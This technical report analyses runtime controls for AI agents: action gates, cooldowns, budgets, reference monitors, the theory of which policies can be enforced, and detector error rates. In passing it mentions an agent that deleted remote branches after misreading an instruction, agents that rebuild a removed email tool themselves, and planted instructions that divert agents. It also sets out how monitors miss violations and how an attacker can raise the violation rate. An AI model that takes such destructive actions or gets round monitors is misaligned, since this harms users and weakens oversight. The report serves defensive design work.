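# Blocking and cooldown in deployed AI systems: what a runtime guarantee of bounded outcomes requires

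## What blocking, cooldown and a bounded outcome mean

People who run an AI system can monitor it by keeping logs, counting errors and raising an alert when something looks wrong. They can also add a controlled response, which automatically changes what the system may do next when a detector or a rule fires. Examples include withholding an answer and disabling a payment function for an hour. The difference between monitoring and a controlled response matters most for AI agents, in which a language model calls tools that send messages, change files or move money, often many times in a row with nobody following in real time.

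Some writers on AI governance hold that monitoring alone cannot guarantee a bounded outcome, meaning a stated limit on the harm a system does. They argue that the system also needs controlled responses. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "response", "bounded" and "guarantee" mean.

### One action, with and without a response

Claude Code is a programming agent made by Anthropic. In its "auto mode", a classifier, rather than the user, approves the agent's riskier commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to delete the matching branches.

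In auto mode that command is only a proposal. It goes first to a detector, here a second language model, which sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The detector makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, and reasons at length only about the commands it flags. Deleting the branches should fail this check, because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. The response is to block the command and return the refusal to the agent as the tool's result, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. If the detector had passed the command, it would have run and deleted the branches. The commit is the moment when an action, such as this deletion, takes effect outside the system.

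Anthropic's incident log also includes a case in which an agent misread an instruction and did delete remote branches, and although the log is accurate, it did not prevent the deletion.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence in general terms. Let s be the current state of the system's surroundings and t the tool call that the agent proposes. The monitor suspends the call and works out the state Δ(s, t) that the call would produce. If the policy forbids that state, the monitor discards the call, the state stays at s, and the agent gets feedback. Otherwise the call runs and the state becomes Δ(s, t). If the monitor only logged its verdict and did not act on it, the next state would be Δ(s, t) in both cases.

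An alert notifies a person, who may well stop the next action. The person can stop the action that triggered the alert only if the system waits for an answer, and a system that waits is already blocking. Auto mode uses both blocking and alerts. When a helper agent returns its work to the agent that delegated it, the classifier reviews what the helper did. If it finds something suspicious, it attaches a warning but still passes the results on.

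Designers have some choice about when an action commits. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a gate that intercepts system calls, a program's requests to the core of the operating system, before they run. *Kairos* (2026) goes further by holding effects in a staging area, so that the monitor can judge them later, when it has more information than it had at the proposal. For example, an email waiting ten minutes in an outbox has not yet committed. *Kairos* points out that the agent must still be told of a refusal, or it will carry on as if the email had been sent.

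### An assistant with three rules

This report uses an example from *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) throughout. An assistant acts for a user through two tools, one that sends email and one that transfers money. The privacy rule forbids emailing personal data to anyone not on an approved list. The daily cap forbids transferring more than a fixed sum c in total to any one recipient in a day. The revocation rule forbids sending anything after the user has withdrawn the assistant's access.

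A program can check the daily cap exactly by keeping a running total for each recipient and day, adding the proposed transfer, and comparing the result with the cap, c. If c is 1,000 and the recipient has already had 700 that day, a transfer of 250 passes but one of 400 does not. Ray takes the date from a trusted clock, which prevents an agent from starting a new total by changing the date. The revocation rule is simpler because the program only has to store whether the user has withdrawn access.

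The privacy rule is different because it depends on what a text means. Software can check exactly whether a recipient is on a list, but a fallible judge has to decide whether the text contains personal data. Such a judge has a miss rate, the share of violating actions it lets through, and a false-block rate, the share of acceptable actions it stops. Forbidding the assistant to email anyone outside the list would make the rule exact, but it would also block every harmless reply to a stranger.

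The same division applies to less tidy cases. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, discusses an agent that buys supplies for a company. "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" and "purchases above EUR 5,000 require human approval" make good runtime rules because they are precise and the facts needed to check them are available before the order goes out. "Supplier ranking should remain fair, explainable, and contestable" does not, and Koch leaves it to design, audit and human review. Products often combine the two kinds of check. Anthropic's auto mode applies a user's fixed rules for denying certain commands before it runs the classifier.

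"Exact" here means exact relative to the rule and the facts the program receives. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing such rules, acknowledges this limit. A monitor can apply its lookup rule correctly and still get the wrong address from a compromised address directory, and it cannot enforce a requirement missing from the policy.

### The kinds of response

Blocking stops one output or action before it takes effect, without affecting the rest of the session. For example, *AgentBouncer* denies a system call that looks malicious during a tool's execution and allows the harmless ones. This kind of check, made after an agent proposes an action but before the action is executed, is called an action gate. An output filter blocks text by pairing a detector with a response, such as refusing to answer or cutting an answer off.

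A gate can also replace a proposed action with an acceptable one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of Agent-C, which replaces non-compliant actions with compliant ones. In Agent-C's own evaluation, this raised the agent's success at its tasks.

Fallback hands the request to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes classifiers that watch for certain biology requests to the company's Fable 5 model. When a classifier flags a request, it goes to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Opus 5 also has a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a weaker model answers the blocked request under a visible notice, and the conversation stays with that model for later requests too, until the user switches back.

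A rate limit is a fixed ceiling on the number of requests or actions in a time window, such as twenty emails an hour for the assistant. It applies from the first email, whether or not anything looks wrong. A budget is a ceiling on cumulative cost or possible loss, such as the daily cap. A rate limit of twenty transfers an hour limits the money at risk only if something else limits the size of each transfer.

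A budget must also count each action before the action commits. In *Agenra*, an attempt uses up quota once the monitor admits it, even if the tool then fails or the outcome stays unknown. If the assistant's gate counted only confirmed transfers, it could admit three transfers of 400 to one recipient before the first confirmation arrived. Together they would exceed the cap of 1,000, even though no single check had gone wrong.

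A cooldown is a period after a trigger during which the system refuses some or all requests or actions. For example, the assistant's operator might close the email tool for half an hour after two blocked emails within ten minutes. Unlike a rate limit, a cooldown does nothing until its trigger fires, so anything the detector misses before then goes through without being slowed.

A full stop ends the run. In auto mode, three denials in a row or twenty in a session stop the model and bring in a human. If no human is available, Anthropic terminates the process. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) contrasts this with a gate that refuses a booking and lets the agent continue. Such a gate can prevent a wrong booking without ensuring that the agent makes the right one.

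Unless the response is a full stop, the agent may try something else, and usually will. If being blocked changes what the agent proposes next, the setting is a closed loop, and measurements made without the block may not apply.

### Three forms of bound

The strongest bound is that some event never happens. The revocation and privacy rules both have this form. Such rules are suitable for a gate because any violation happens at a definite point. Ray calls the finite sequence of actions up to that point a bad prefix, and nothing done later can repair it. A gate that can identify which actions would complete a bad prefix only needs to refuse those actions.

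Refusing an action must itself be harmless. When the gate blocks an action, the system falls back on a safe default, which in Ray's model means that nothing happens outside the system. This is reasonable for the assistant, since an unsent email breaks none of the three rules. It is less reasonable for the glucose monitor in *Governing AI that actually listens*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The monitor has to decide at two in the morning whether to give a patient insulin, and doing nothing may injure the patient.

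A second form of bound allows harm but limits the total loss in a given window to at most B. The daily cap provides this kind of bound only for each recipient separately, limiting the loss to any one of them to c. Payments to fifty recipients can therefore total 50c in a day, and if the assistant may pay anyone, the cap doesn't limit the user's total loss. Limiting that total requires a budget that covers all recipients together.

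The weakest form limits only the probability that an episode, meaning one run of the system from start to finish, contains a violation. That probability is at most d. When a rule depends on a fallible judge, only this form is still available. If d is one in a thousand and the system runs ten thousand episodes a day, the bound allows an average of ten episodes with violations a day, and it does not limit how severe those violations are.

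Solko-Breslin and colleagues show how a gate might work towards such a limit. It computes an upper estimate of the probability that the agent's conduct so far, together with the proposed action, violates the policy, and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. As long as the estimate is never lower than the true probability, every action that passes has a true risk no higher than the threshold. In their example, an agent tries to send out text that depends on two earlier messages, and a classifier gives a probability of 0.45 that the first contains protected information and 0.25 that the second does. A gate that tests each message against a threshold of 0.5 lets both through. But the probability that at least one of them is sensitive is about 0.59 if the two are independent, and could be as high as 0.70 if they are not.

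None of these bounds promises that the system does its job. An assistant that blocks everything satisfies all three.

### The reference monitor

Computer security researchers had this idea long before language models existed. In 1972, a panel working for the US Air Force studied how to secure a computer shared by users with different security clearances, any of whom might be hostile. Its report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do.

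Anderson set three requirements. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because anyone who can alter it can switch off the protection. The system must always invoke it, because any program that escapes the check must itself be trusted. And it must be small enough to analyze and test completely; otherwise nobody can know that the other two requirements hold. The report then compared GCOS III, a commercial operating system running on a Honeywell computer, with these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that check while most of the operating system ran on the user's behalf. Treating the operating system as the monitor therefore meant verifying 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

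The requirements carry over to AI agents with little change. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues that the monitor must sit outside the model. A rule written into the prompt reaches the model in the same stream of text as the untrusted material it is meant to control, and that material can override it. The monitor must also check every path by which the agent can cause an effect. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a mailbox. If a gate checks each request the agent submits, but the agent can also delete or send messages by another route, the gate's approval guarantees very little.

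The requirement to be small enough to verify is hard to meet. *Agenra* partly meets it with a core of code that has machine-checked proofs, though its users must still trust the compiler and the runtime system. A language model used as the judge in a gate is far larger than anything Anderson's panel would have accepted.

### The claim

An article published by ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security managers, makes one of the strongest cases for controlled responses. It argues that an organisation needs proof of what its AI systems did, but that such proof comes too late to prevent harm. In its example, an employee asks an internal assistant to summarise a sensitive transaction, and the answer draws on documents the employee has no clearance to read. A perfect record would help investigators but would not prevent the disclosure.

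On this view, an AI system counts as governed only when it can allow, constrain, stop or escalate an action before it causes harm. The article distinguishes software that makes a decision from the mechanism that enforces it, and says that many firms have only the former, so they score risks and detect anomalies while the workflow continues. It says most enterprise deployments have "instrumentation without intervention", but gives no figures. IAPP publishes a similar complaint that inventories, risk registers and after-the-fact reviews govern only the organisation, not the AI itself.

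*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) takes a similar but distinct position. It holds that a governance system which does not track how fast its estimate of risk is changing "cannot prevent boundary crossings". The paper thus treats a certain kind of watching as necessary, whereas ISACA's author treats acting as necessary. It limits this result to its own framework.

The strong claim is that if a deployed AI system can take a harmful action, and no controlled response stands between its proposals and their commit, nobody can guarantee any of the three bounds for it. Without that response, the action goes ahead whatever the monitor records. Such a system may still run for years without doing harm, since the claim concerns only what anyone can guarantee. The converse, that adding a response is enough to secure a bound, is a separate and much more demanding claim.

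## Proofs about gates with an error-free detector

We assume for now that a gate's detector always correctly identifies whether a proposed action would break a rule. This is nearly true for the daily cap and the revocation rule. It is false for the privacy rule, but the assumption is still useful there because it lets us prove or refute the strong claim.

### The argument and its exceptions

Let M be the set of all action sequences that the model might propose in use, given any input from users, documents or web pages. Let P be the set of sequences that respect the bound. With no response, the committed sequence equals the proposed sequence. The bound is then certain only if every sequence in M is also in P, so guaranteeing it requires a claim about everything the model might propose.

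A gate removes the need for such a claim. If the gate refuses every action that would take the committed sequence outside P, the bound holds for every model M, even one that follows an attacker's instructions.

The reasoning is sound, but it does not prove the strong claim, which covered every system that can take a harmful action. For a bound of the form "this event never happens", the strong claim is true almost by definition, since M contains a sequence with the event and nothing blocks it. For the other forms, the claim does not follow. If no sequence in M loses more than 40 dollars, the system can do harm and still stay under a cap of 100. A model that emails personal data in one episode out of a million stays well within a limit of one in a thousand without a gate. That rate is hard to know, however. Testers can estimate it on the inputs they expect, but a guarantee must also cover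 the other inputs an attacker will pick.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) treats even a bound that seems to come from how a system was built as a check. In its framework, a policy is a function of the agent's identity, its path so far, the action it proposes and a state shared between agents, and its value is the probability that the action breaks a rule. Access control is the special case that depends only on the agent and the type of action. Its value is 0 if the type is on the agent's list and 1 if it is not. An agent without an email tool therefore sends no emails, just like an agent whose gate refuses every email. By contrast, an instruction in the prompt makes some sequences in M less likely without removing any.

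Whether a missing tool counts as a block is mostly a question of terminology. It matters more that the agent really lacks the ability. Kaptein and colleagues mention agents that can run code and could write their own function for sending email, in which case removing the email tool from the list does not bound what the agent can do.

Suppose the assistant can pay only from a bank account that holds 100 dollars and has no overdraft. Its operator has installed no gate, but the bank has one, so the assistant cannot lose more than 100 dollars. If the assistant transfers 70 dollars and then tries to transfer 60, the bank compares 60 with the remaining balance of 30 and declines. This is a budget check before commit, like the daily cap, but the bank runs it. If the bank allowed an overdraft, the 100-dollar bound would no longer hold. The account is therefore not an exception to the claim, but it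 shows that the block need not belong to the AI system. A purse with 100 dollars in coins would be a better exception, because spending stops when the coins run out, without anyone having to refuse a payment.

The clearest exception is a program that someone has proved correct. Schneider points out in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a program needs no run-time mechanism if analysis shows that it cannot violate the policy. His example is proof-carrying code, which comes with a proof that M lies inside P. Anyone can check this proof by machine before the program starts.

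Kaptein and colleagues think the same cannot be done for an agent built on a language model, because such an agent may act differently each time, which leaves no single behaviour to verify. As it stands, this argument is too broad, since verification tools routinely establish facts about programs with many possible runs by covering all of them. A better reason is the size of M. A language model normally gives every possible next fragment of text some probability above zero, unless the sampling method discards the unlikely ones, so M contains nearly every sequence of calls that the tools will accept. Getting M inside P then means restricting the tools, which returns us to the examples of the missing email tool and the bank.

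A weaker claim holds in all of these cases. To guarantee a bound, either someone must establish that the model's own proposals respect it, or something outside the model must prevent violating proposals from committing. Nobody has yet shown how to do the first for large language model agents with powerful tools.

### Safety, liveness and execution monitors

An outside mechanism cannot secure every kind of requirement, even with a perfect detector. Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. "Safety" is a technical term here, and the bad thing need not be serious. A requirement is a safety property if every sequence of actions that violates it has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, that no later action can repair. It is a liveness property if every finite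 sequence of actions can be continued in a way that satisfies it.

The revocation rule is a safety property, and its bad prefixes end with the first message that the assistant sends after losing access. "Every payment is eventually confirmed" is not a safety property, because a payment that has waited a year may still be confirmed tomorrow, so no one can ever observe a violation. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property. "Every payment is confirmed within ten minutes" is violated once a payment has gone ten minutes without confirmation.

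Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to break a policy. He showed that they can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor observes only one execution, so the policy must be one that each execution meets or fails on its own. The monitor also has no information about future steps, so it must stop the program if ending there would break the policy, even though a later step might have made the execution acceptable. Finally, any rejection must come after finitely many steps. A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property.

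This argument rules out enforcing some familiar requirements, because they are not properties of single executions. Schneider's example is information flow. Whether a secret value influences a public one in a given run depends on what the public value would have been in other runs, and a monitor has no access to those. A rule that a purchasing agent must rank two suppliers alike if they differ only in nationality raises the same problem. Part of Koch's demand for fair supplier rankings is therefore unenforceable at runtime, however good the detector.

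A simple policy from the same paper forbids a program to send messages once it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and a rule that sending is acceptable only in the "no file read yet" state. Whether sending is allowed thus depends on what the program did earlier, but the monitor needs to store only one fact to decide. Schneider adds that the monitor's definition of "send" must cover even obscure ways of sending, which is the same demand for a complete check that Anderson makes.

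When two monitors of this kind run side by side, they enforce both policies. A monitor for a stricter rule also enforces the looser one, because ruling out more executions never violates a safety property.

The converse of the result is false, since some safety properties cannot be enforced by any monitor. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. A violation happens at a definite moment, but it is completed by the passing of time, which a monitor cannot stop. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program, after which there are no more steps to count. Unusually, blocking a step and telling the program so would not be enough here, because the program would continue and the count would keep rising.

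Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), stated the missing condition exactly. They distinguish controllable actions, which the mechanism can prevent, from those it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock or an administrator's change to someone's permissions. A mechanism can enforce a policy only if every violation results from a controllable action. A rule that every request receives a delivery within three time units fails this test. The sequence is still acceptable after the third tick, but the fourth makes it a violation, and the mechanism cannot prevent that tick. The insulin case from IAPP has the same structure, since what injures the patient may be the absence of an action. A gate that can only refuse doses cannot ensure that one arrives on time.

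### Theorem 1, and payments that wait for confirmation

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can change a program's actions as well as terminate the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, analysed monitors that can terminate a program, suppress single actions, and insert actions. Because these monitors can suppress an action and insert it later, they can enforce some properties that are not safety properties. For example, to enforce the rule that every payment is eventually confirmed, such a monitor holds each payment in a buffer and releases it when the confirmation arrives. If no confirmation arrives, the monitor never releases the payment, so the rule is not broken.

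This solution assumes that the payment can wait and the confirmation can arrive before the money moves. Ray asks what can still be guaranteed when neither is true, because the gate must decide on each action immediately and cannot undo a committed one. His gate reads the committed actions in order, the proposed action, and a fixed list of yes-or-no facts, which are always correct in this part of the theory. It then allows the action, blocks it, or substitutes another.

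Ray requires the gate to be sound and transparent. A gate is sound if the committed actions never complete a bad prefix, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it passes every proposal unchanged when the agent's proposals comply throughout. Without transparency the problem would be trivial, because a gate that blocks everything is sound.

Theorem 1 states that, for any policy that at least one sequence satisfies, a gate can enforce the policy soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate's program can recognise the policy's good prefixes. A good prefix is a beginning that can still be continued into a sequence that satisfies the policy. The program in the theorem is a register automaton, a machine with finitely many states, a few registers for data such as a name, and counters such as a running total for each recipient. The same holds for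 programs of any kind, provided that some algorithm can decide which prefixes are good.

One direction of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate runs the recogniser on the committed actions, tests each proposed action on it, and refuses exactly those that would put it in a bad state. For the daily cap, this is the running-total check. Soundness covers every possible series of proposals, so the guarantee still holds if the agent responds to a refusal by proposing something worse.

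Conversely, a sound and transparent gate can enforce only safety properties. If a policy is not a safety property, some infinite sequence x violates it even though every finite beginning of x can be extended to a compliant sequence. Suppose the agent proposes x, one action at a time. At each step, some compliant sequence begins with the actions proposed so far, so transparency requires the gate to allow the latest one. The gate therefore allows all of x, which violates the policy, so it is not sound.

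In the payment example, x is a payment that is never followed by anything relevant. The compliant sequence is the same payment followed by a confirmation. The two are identical when the gate must decide on the payment. If the gate blocks it, it obstructs an agent that was going to comply; if the gate allows it, the money is gone and no later refusal can bring about the confirmation. Ray shows that deciding at random does not solve this problem. Replacing the payment with another action does not solve it either, although a well-chosen replacement can make a refusal less harmful. The theorem covers referring the decision to a person only if that person always picks a compliant action, and Ray proves nothing about people who make mistakes.

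The impossibility depends on transparency, so an operator who mainly wants a bound can enforce a stricter rule and accept some obstruction. For example, the gate could refuse any payment while an earlier one is still unconfirmed. This rule is a safety property, and if no single payment may exceed 400 dollars, at most 400 dollars is ever awaiting confirmation. However, the gate also stops an agent that would have made two payments and had both confirmed. Another option is to stage effects before they commit, as *Kairos* does with outgoing email. Staging gives the gate back some of the power of edit automata, but only for effects that can wait.

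Theorem 1 also relies on the assumption in Ray's model that the safe default is harmless, so it leaves out the delays and retries that a refusal causes.

### Checking the rules before deployment

A gate can perfectly enforce a useless rule, for instance one that never forbids anything because it contains an error. An operator would like a tool that checks in advance whether a set of rules can ever forbid anything. Ray proves that no such tool can exist for sufficiently expressive rule languages.

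The proof uses a Minsky machine, a minimal computer whose program can add one to either of two counters, subtract one, and test whether a counter is zero. It can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it will halt. Ray turns any such machine into a policy. Each action of a certain kind advances the machine by one instruction, and the policy forbids the action that would halt it. The policy therefore forbids an action exactly when the machine halts. A tool that could decide, for every policy, whether it ever forbids an action could also decide which machines halt, which is impossible.

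An operator can still run the gate despite this result, because at run time the gate only has to take one step of the machine and examine the resulting state. But the operator cannot check every rule set in advance, which matters most for rules that nobody has seen fire.

Many of the rules operators want do not have this problem. Ray describes a restricted language in which counters can only increase. Each test compares one counter, or one counter plus the proposed amount, with a fixed number. A rule about one recipient may read only that recipient's totals, and separate rules may not refer to each other. For this language the question is in PSPACE, which means an algorithm can answer it using memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the rules, though the algorithm may take exponential time.

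Two facts make the analysis possible. First, a total never falls, so all totals above the largest number in the rules have the same consequences. With a cap of 1,000 whole dollars, the analysis has to distinguish only 1,002 cases, the totals from 0 to 1,000 and "more than 1,000", instead of infinitely many. Second, recipients do not affect one another, so a recipient's total can exceed the cap when there are many recipients if and only if it can when there is only one. The analysis therefore needs to examine only one recipient, even if the assistant will pay thousands of them.

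The daily cap and the revocation rule can be written in this language, as can quotas on a fixed list of resources, rate limits, and a rule that a user must log in before opening a record. For a limit that starts afresh each day, Ray gives each combination of recipient and day its own counter, so no counter has to return to zero. The trusted clock is outside the language, and if it is wrong, the analysis is still valid for the dates it supplied.

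A small addition can put a rule outside the language. For example, "Refunds to a customer may not exceed that customer's payments" compares two growing totals. Ray notes that allowing such comparisons can give the language the same power as counters that go down, which makes analysis undecidable again. This particular rule may still be possible to analyse, but his method does not cover it.

Basin and colleagues studied whether any mechanism can enforce a given policy when some actions are beyond its control. They showed that this question is decidable for policies that a finite-state machine can describe, but undecidable for the richer class that context-free grammars can describe. For finite-state policies, they also showed how to construct the mechanism from the policy.

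### A cooldown is a block with a memory

To the gate, a cooldown is a series of blocks. For the assistant whose email tool closes for half an hour after two blocked emails within ten minutes, the gate stores the time of the last blocked email and a reopening time u. If it blocks a second email at time t, less than ten minutes after the previous one, it sets u to t plus thirty minutes. It then refuses every email attempted before u. Each refusal is an ordinary block whose condition depends on the history and the clock instead of the email's content.

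The same construction works for any cooldown, whatever triggers it and however long it lasts, so a gate with a memory and a trusted clock can do everything a cooldown does. A full stop is the special case in which u is never reached. A cooldown by itself cannot do everything a gate does, because it cannot refuse the action that triggers it. If that action is harmful, the cooldown starts too late to prevent the harm.

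One example in Basin and colleagues is in effect a cooldown, in which nobody may log in for at least three time units after a failure. The mechanism cannot prevent failures or stop the clock, but it can enforce this rule because it can observe both failures and clock ticks and can refuse logins. It must wait for four ticks rather than three, because a failure just before the first tick and a login just after the third could be little more than two time units apart. The waiting period never begins if the mechanism does not detect the failure, and it ends early if someone can make the clock run fast.

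Ray's gate reads only committed actions, and a blocked email leaves none. To count its own refusals, a gate must record them as events, as Basin and colleagues do with failures. Ray does not list cooldowns among his analysable rules, but a fixed-length cooldown fits easily if the gate also receives clock ticks as events. The assistant's thirty-minute cooldown takes about thirty states and does not need a counter that can decrease.

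With an error-free detector and the privacy rule, a cooldown adds nothing to the bound. The gate already blocks every email that breaks the rule, so the only further emails a cooldown stops are acceptable ones. Cooldowns can help when the detector sometimes misses a violation, or when the response comes only after some damage has been done.

### Responses that come after the commit

Many deployed controls respond late. A monitor reads the log, an alarm sounds, and a person or a script closes the account. If money is lost at a rate r, detection takes time D, and stopping the losses takes a further time R, the total loss is r × (D + R). For example, a faulty agent that loses 500 dollars a minute loses 5,000 dollars if the alarm takes six minutes and closing the account takes another four.

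To keep the loss from one incident within B, the two delays together must therefore not exceed B / r. If losses run at 500 dollars a minute, a cap of 1,000 dollars allows two minutes for both delays. A response after the commit can still cap the loss, and to that extent the case for acting before the commit is weaker than it appears in ISACA's article.

But the numbers in the condition have to be maxima. An average delay of two minutes does not limit the delay on a night when the person on call is asleep. The rate needs a maximum as well. If the assistant can transfer 50,000 dollars in a single action, no response after the commit is fast enough to hold the loss to 1,000 dollars. Something must keep transfers small and infrequent, usually a cap, a rate limit or a bank balance, all of which block transfers before they commit. The late response therefore secures its bound only because another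 control limits how much can happen during the delay.

A late response cannot guarantee that an event never happens. Deleting a branch with no backup or publishing a patient's record takes one action, and the harm is complete when that action commits. If the detector needs ten seconds and runs before the commit, the action just waits ten seconds. This is the main argument for refusing before the commit, since the detector's delay then slows the action instead of letting harm through. For some actions, as with the insulin, speed matters.

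*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models large numbers of AI agents that run on the same underlying model and whose failures can spread through the financial system. Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve researchers writing in their own names, distinguish reversible harm, which timely intervention may contain, from irreversible harm. For irreversible harm they derive what they call a runtime impossibility. The probability that the system ever leaves its safe region depends only on how often irreversible events arise, and is the same under every run-time policy. Their abstract describes these policies as guardrails and circuit breakers, so a reader could easily take the result to mean that gates do not work.

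The impossibility follows from an assumption called commit-exogeneity, which says that the runtime controller has no influence over whether or when the irreversible action commits. A companion result, that detection cannot substitute for prevention, rests on a similar axiom that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. So "runtime control" in this work does not include refusal before commit, at least for the actions that matter most. In the terms of Basin and colleagues, the assumption makes the harmful action observable but not controllable, so the impossibility is hardly surprising.

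In Nagaraj and Lee's equations, harmful actions arrive at a rate λ. If the rate is constant, the probability of at least one in a period T is 1 − e^(−λT). Review that intercepts a share c of them lowers the rate to (1 − c)λ. Suppose λ is one in a hundred days and T is a hundred days. The probability is then about 63 per cent without interception, about 10 per cent if a gate refuses nine in ten of the actions, and zero if it refuses all of them. Only the axiom rules out applying this calculation to irreversible actions. Nagaraj and Lee recommend prevention instead of run-time control, and their example is removing the agent's ability to cause the catastrophe. By the earlier reasoning about missing tools, a gate that always refuses the catastrophic action has the same effect on which actions commit.

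The assumption is nonetheless true of many real deployments, and the pessimism is justified there. It holds when the facts that reveal the harm emerge only after the action, when the harm arises from many agents' combined actions but each gate checks only one agent, or when the operator has no place to put a gate. Kaptein and colleagues mention agent services from outside suppliers that give the customer a log of the agent's actions but no way to intercept them beforehand. The customer can analyse the log and cancel the contract, but every action in the log has already committed.

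## Proofs about gates whose detector makes mistakes

A gate that enforces the privacy rule relies on a detector that makes mistakes, so it can only limit the probability that an episode contains a violation. The lowest achievable limit depends on the detector, the length of the episode, and how many acceptable actions the operator is willing to have blocked.

### The trade-off between misses and false blocks

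Most detectors give each action a score, and the gate blocks whatever scores at or above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more violations and also stops more acceptable actions. Suppose the assistant's detector gives every email one of three scores, with these invented frequencies:

| Score | Share of violating emails | Share of acceptable emails |
|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 5% |
| Medium | 25% | 15% |
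| Low | 5% | 80% |

Blocking only the high-scoring emails gives a miss rate of 30 per cent and a false-block rate of 5 per cent. Blocking the medium-scoring ones as well lowers the miss rate to 5 per cent and raises the false-block rate to 20 per cent. To reach a miss rate of 1 per cent, the gate must also block four in five of the low-scoring emails, picked at random, which raises the false-block rate to 84 per cent. To reach a miss rate of zero, it must block every email.

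No other rule based on the same scores does better, as the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933. A score's likelihood ratio is its share among violating emails divided by its share among acceptable ones. The ratio is 14 for a high score, about 1.7 for a medium one and about 0.06 for a low one. The best gate blocks emails with the highest ratio first and works downwards until it reaches the required miss rate. Any other order blocks more acceptable emails for the same miss rate. Catching a further 5 per cent of the violating emails means blocking a further 3 per cent of the acceptable ones if the gate takes them from the medium group, and 80 per cent if it takes them from the low group.

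Ray applies this result to gates. As long as blocking does not affect what the agent proposes, no rule, ensemble of detectors or wrapper that uses the same information can do better than the curve of best pairs. A wrapper can rescale the scores or add a second threshold, but it cannot separate two emails that received the same score.

Giving a detector more information can shift the curve. Ray built 123 pairs of tool calls from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while exposed to planted instructions meant to divert them. The two calls in each pair had the same action and instruction text, and differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's untrusted output. A detector that sees only the action can do no better than chance on these pairs. When also given the source, a 7-billion-parameter model scored the unauthorised call higher in 116 pairs.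 A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 pairs and scored the two calls equally in the rest, so a detector may not use the source even when it is given.

A second detector also adds information if the gate had only one score before. How much it helps depends on whether the two detectors miss the same violations. Suppose each misses 10 per cent of violations and flags 5 per cent of acceptable actions, and the gate blocks whenever either flags something. Together they miss 1 per cent of violations if their errors are independent, 10 per cent if the errors coincide, and possibly none if the errors never overlap. The false-block rate is between 5 and 10 per cent. An operator cannot determine which case applies from the separate error rates alone.

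### From one action to an episode

Let b be the miss rate on a single action, and suppose that all H proposals in an episode violate the rule. If the detector's errors are independent, it catches every violation with probability (1 − b)^H. The probability that at least one gets through is therefore

1 − (1 − b)^H.

With a miss rate of 1 per cent and 100 steps, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. To hold it to 5 per cent, the miss rate b can be at most 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.05 per cent, which is about one miss in 2,000 violations. The invented email detector could reach that rate only by blocking more than 99 per cent of acceptable emails.

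An agent whose every proposal violates the rule is probably under an attacker's control. In ordinary use, most proposals are acceptable. If each proposal violates the rule with probability q, independently of the others, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − qb)^H. With q at 1 per cent, a miss rate of 1 per cent gives only about a 1 per cent chance of a violation in 100 steps. The miss rate can be as high as about 5.1 per cent and still meet the 5 per cent target. The invented detector achieves this by blocking high and medium scores, which also blocks one acceptable email in five.

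The same gate performs very differently if q changes. At a miss rate of 5 per cent, it meets the target in ordinary use, but when every proposal is a violation, at least one gets through in more than 99 per cent of episodes. An operator who quotes only the figure for ordinary use is assuming that q will stay at its ordinary level, but an attacker would raise it.

The chance of a violation can be bounded without assuming that the detector's errors are independent. However the errors depend on one another, the chance of at least one miss is never more than the sum of the chances at each step, which is at most H × b. For a 5 per cent target over 100 steps, this bound requires a miss rate of 0.050 per cent, compared with 0.051 per cent if the errors are independent. Dependence can also lower the chance of a violation, which is just b if the detector misses either everything in an episode or nothing.

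### A certificate from past violations

To use the formula, the operator must obtain a value for b. Ray uses conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from examples without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed.

The operator collects n actions known to be violations and has the detector score each one. If the target for an episode of H steps is δ, each step may have a miss rate of δ/H. The operator then sets the threshold to the k-th lowest score, where k is (n + 1) × δ/H rounded down.

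With 99 known violations, a single action and a target of 5 per cent, k is 5, so a new violation gets through only if it scores below the fifth-lowest known violation. If the new violation is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, the chance of this is at most 5 in 100. The argument relies only on the ranking, so it works for a poor detector as well as for a good one. A poor detector gives some violations low scores, which lowers the threshold and causes more false blocks.

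The new violation is equally likely to take any place if the old and new violations are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would leave all the probabilities unchanged. A new tool or a new group of users can break exchangeability if it leads to violations of a different kind. The certificate weakens when an adversary can alter the detector's input.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration samples the operator might have drawn, so an operator with an unlucky sample may run above the target without finding out.

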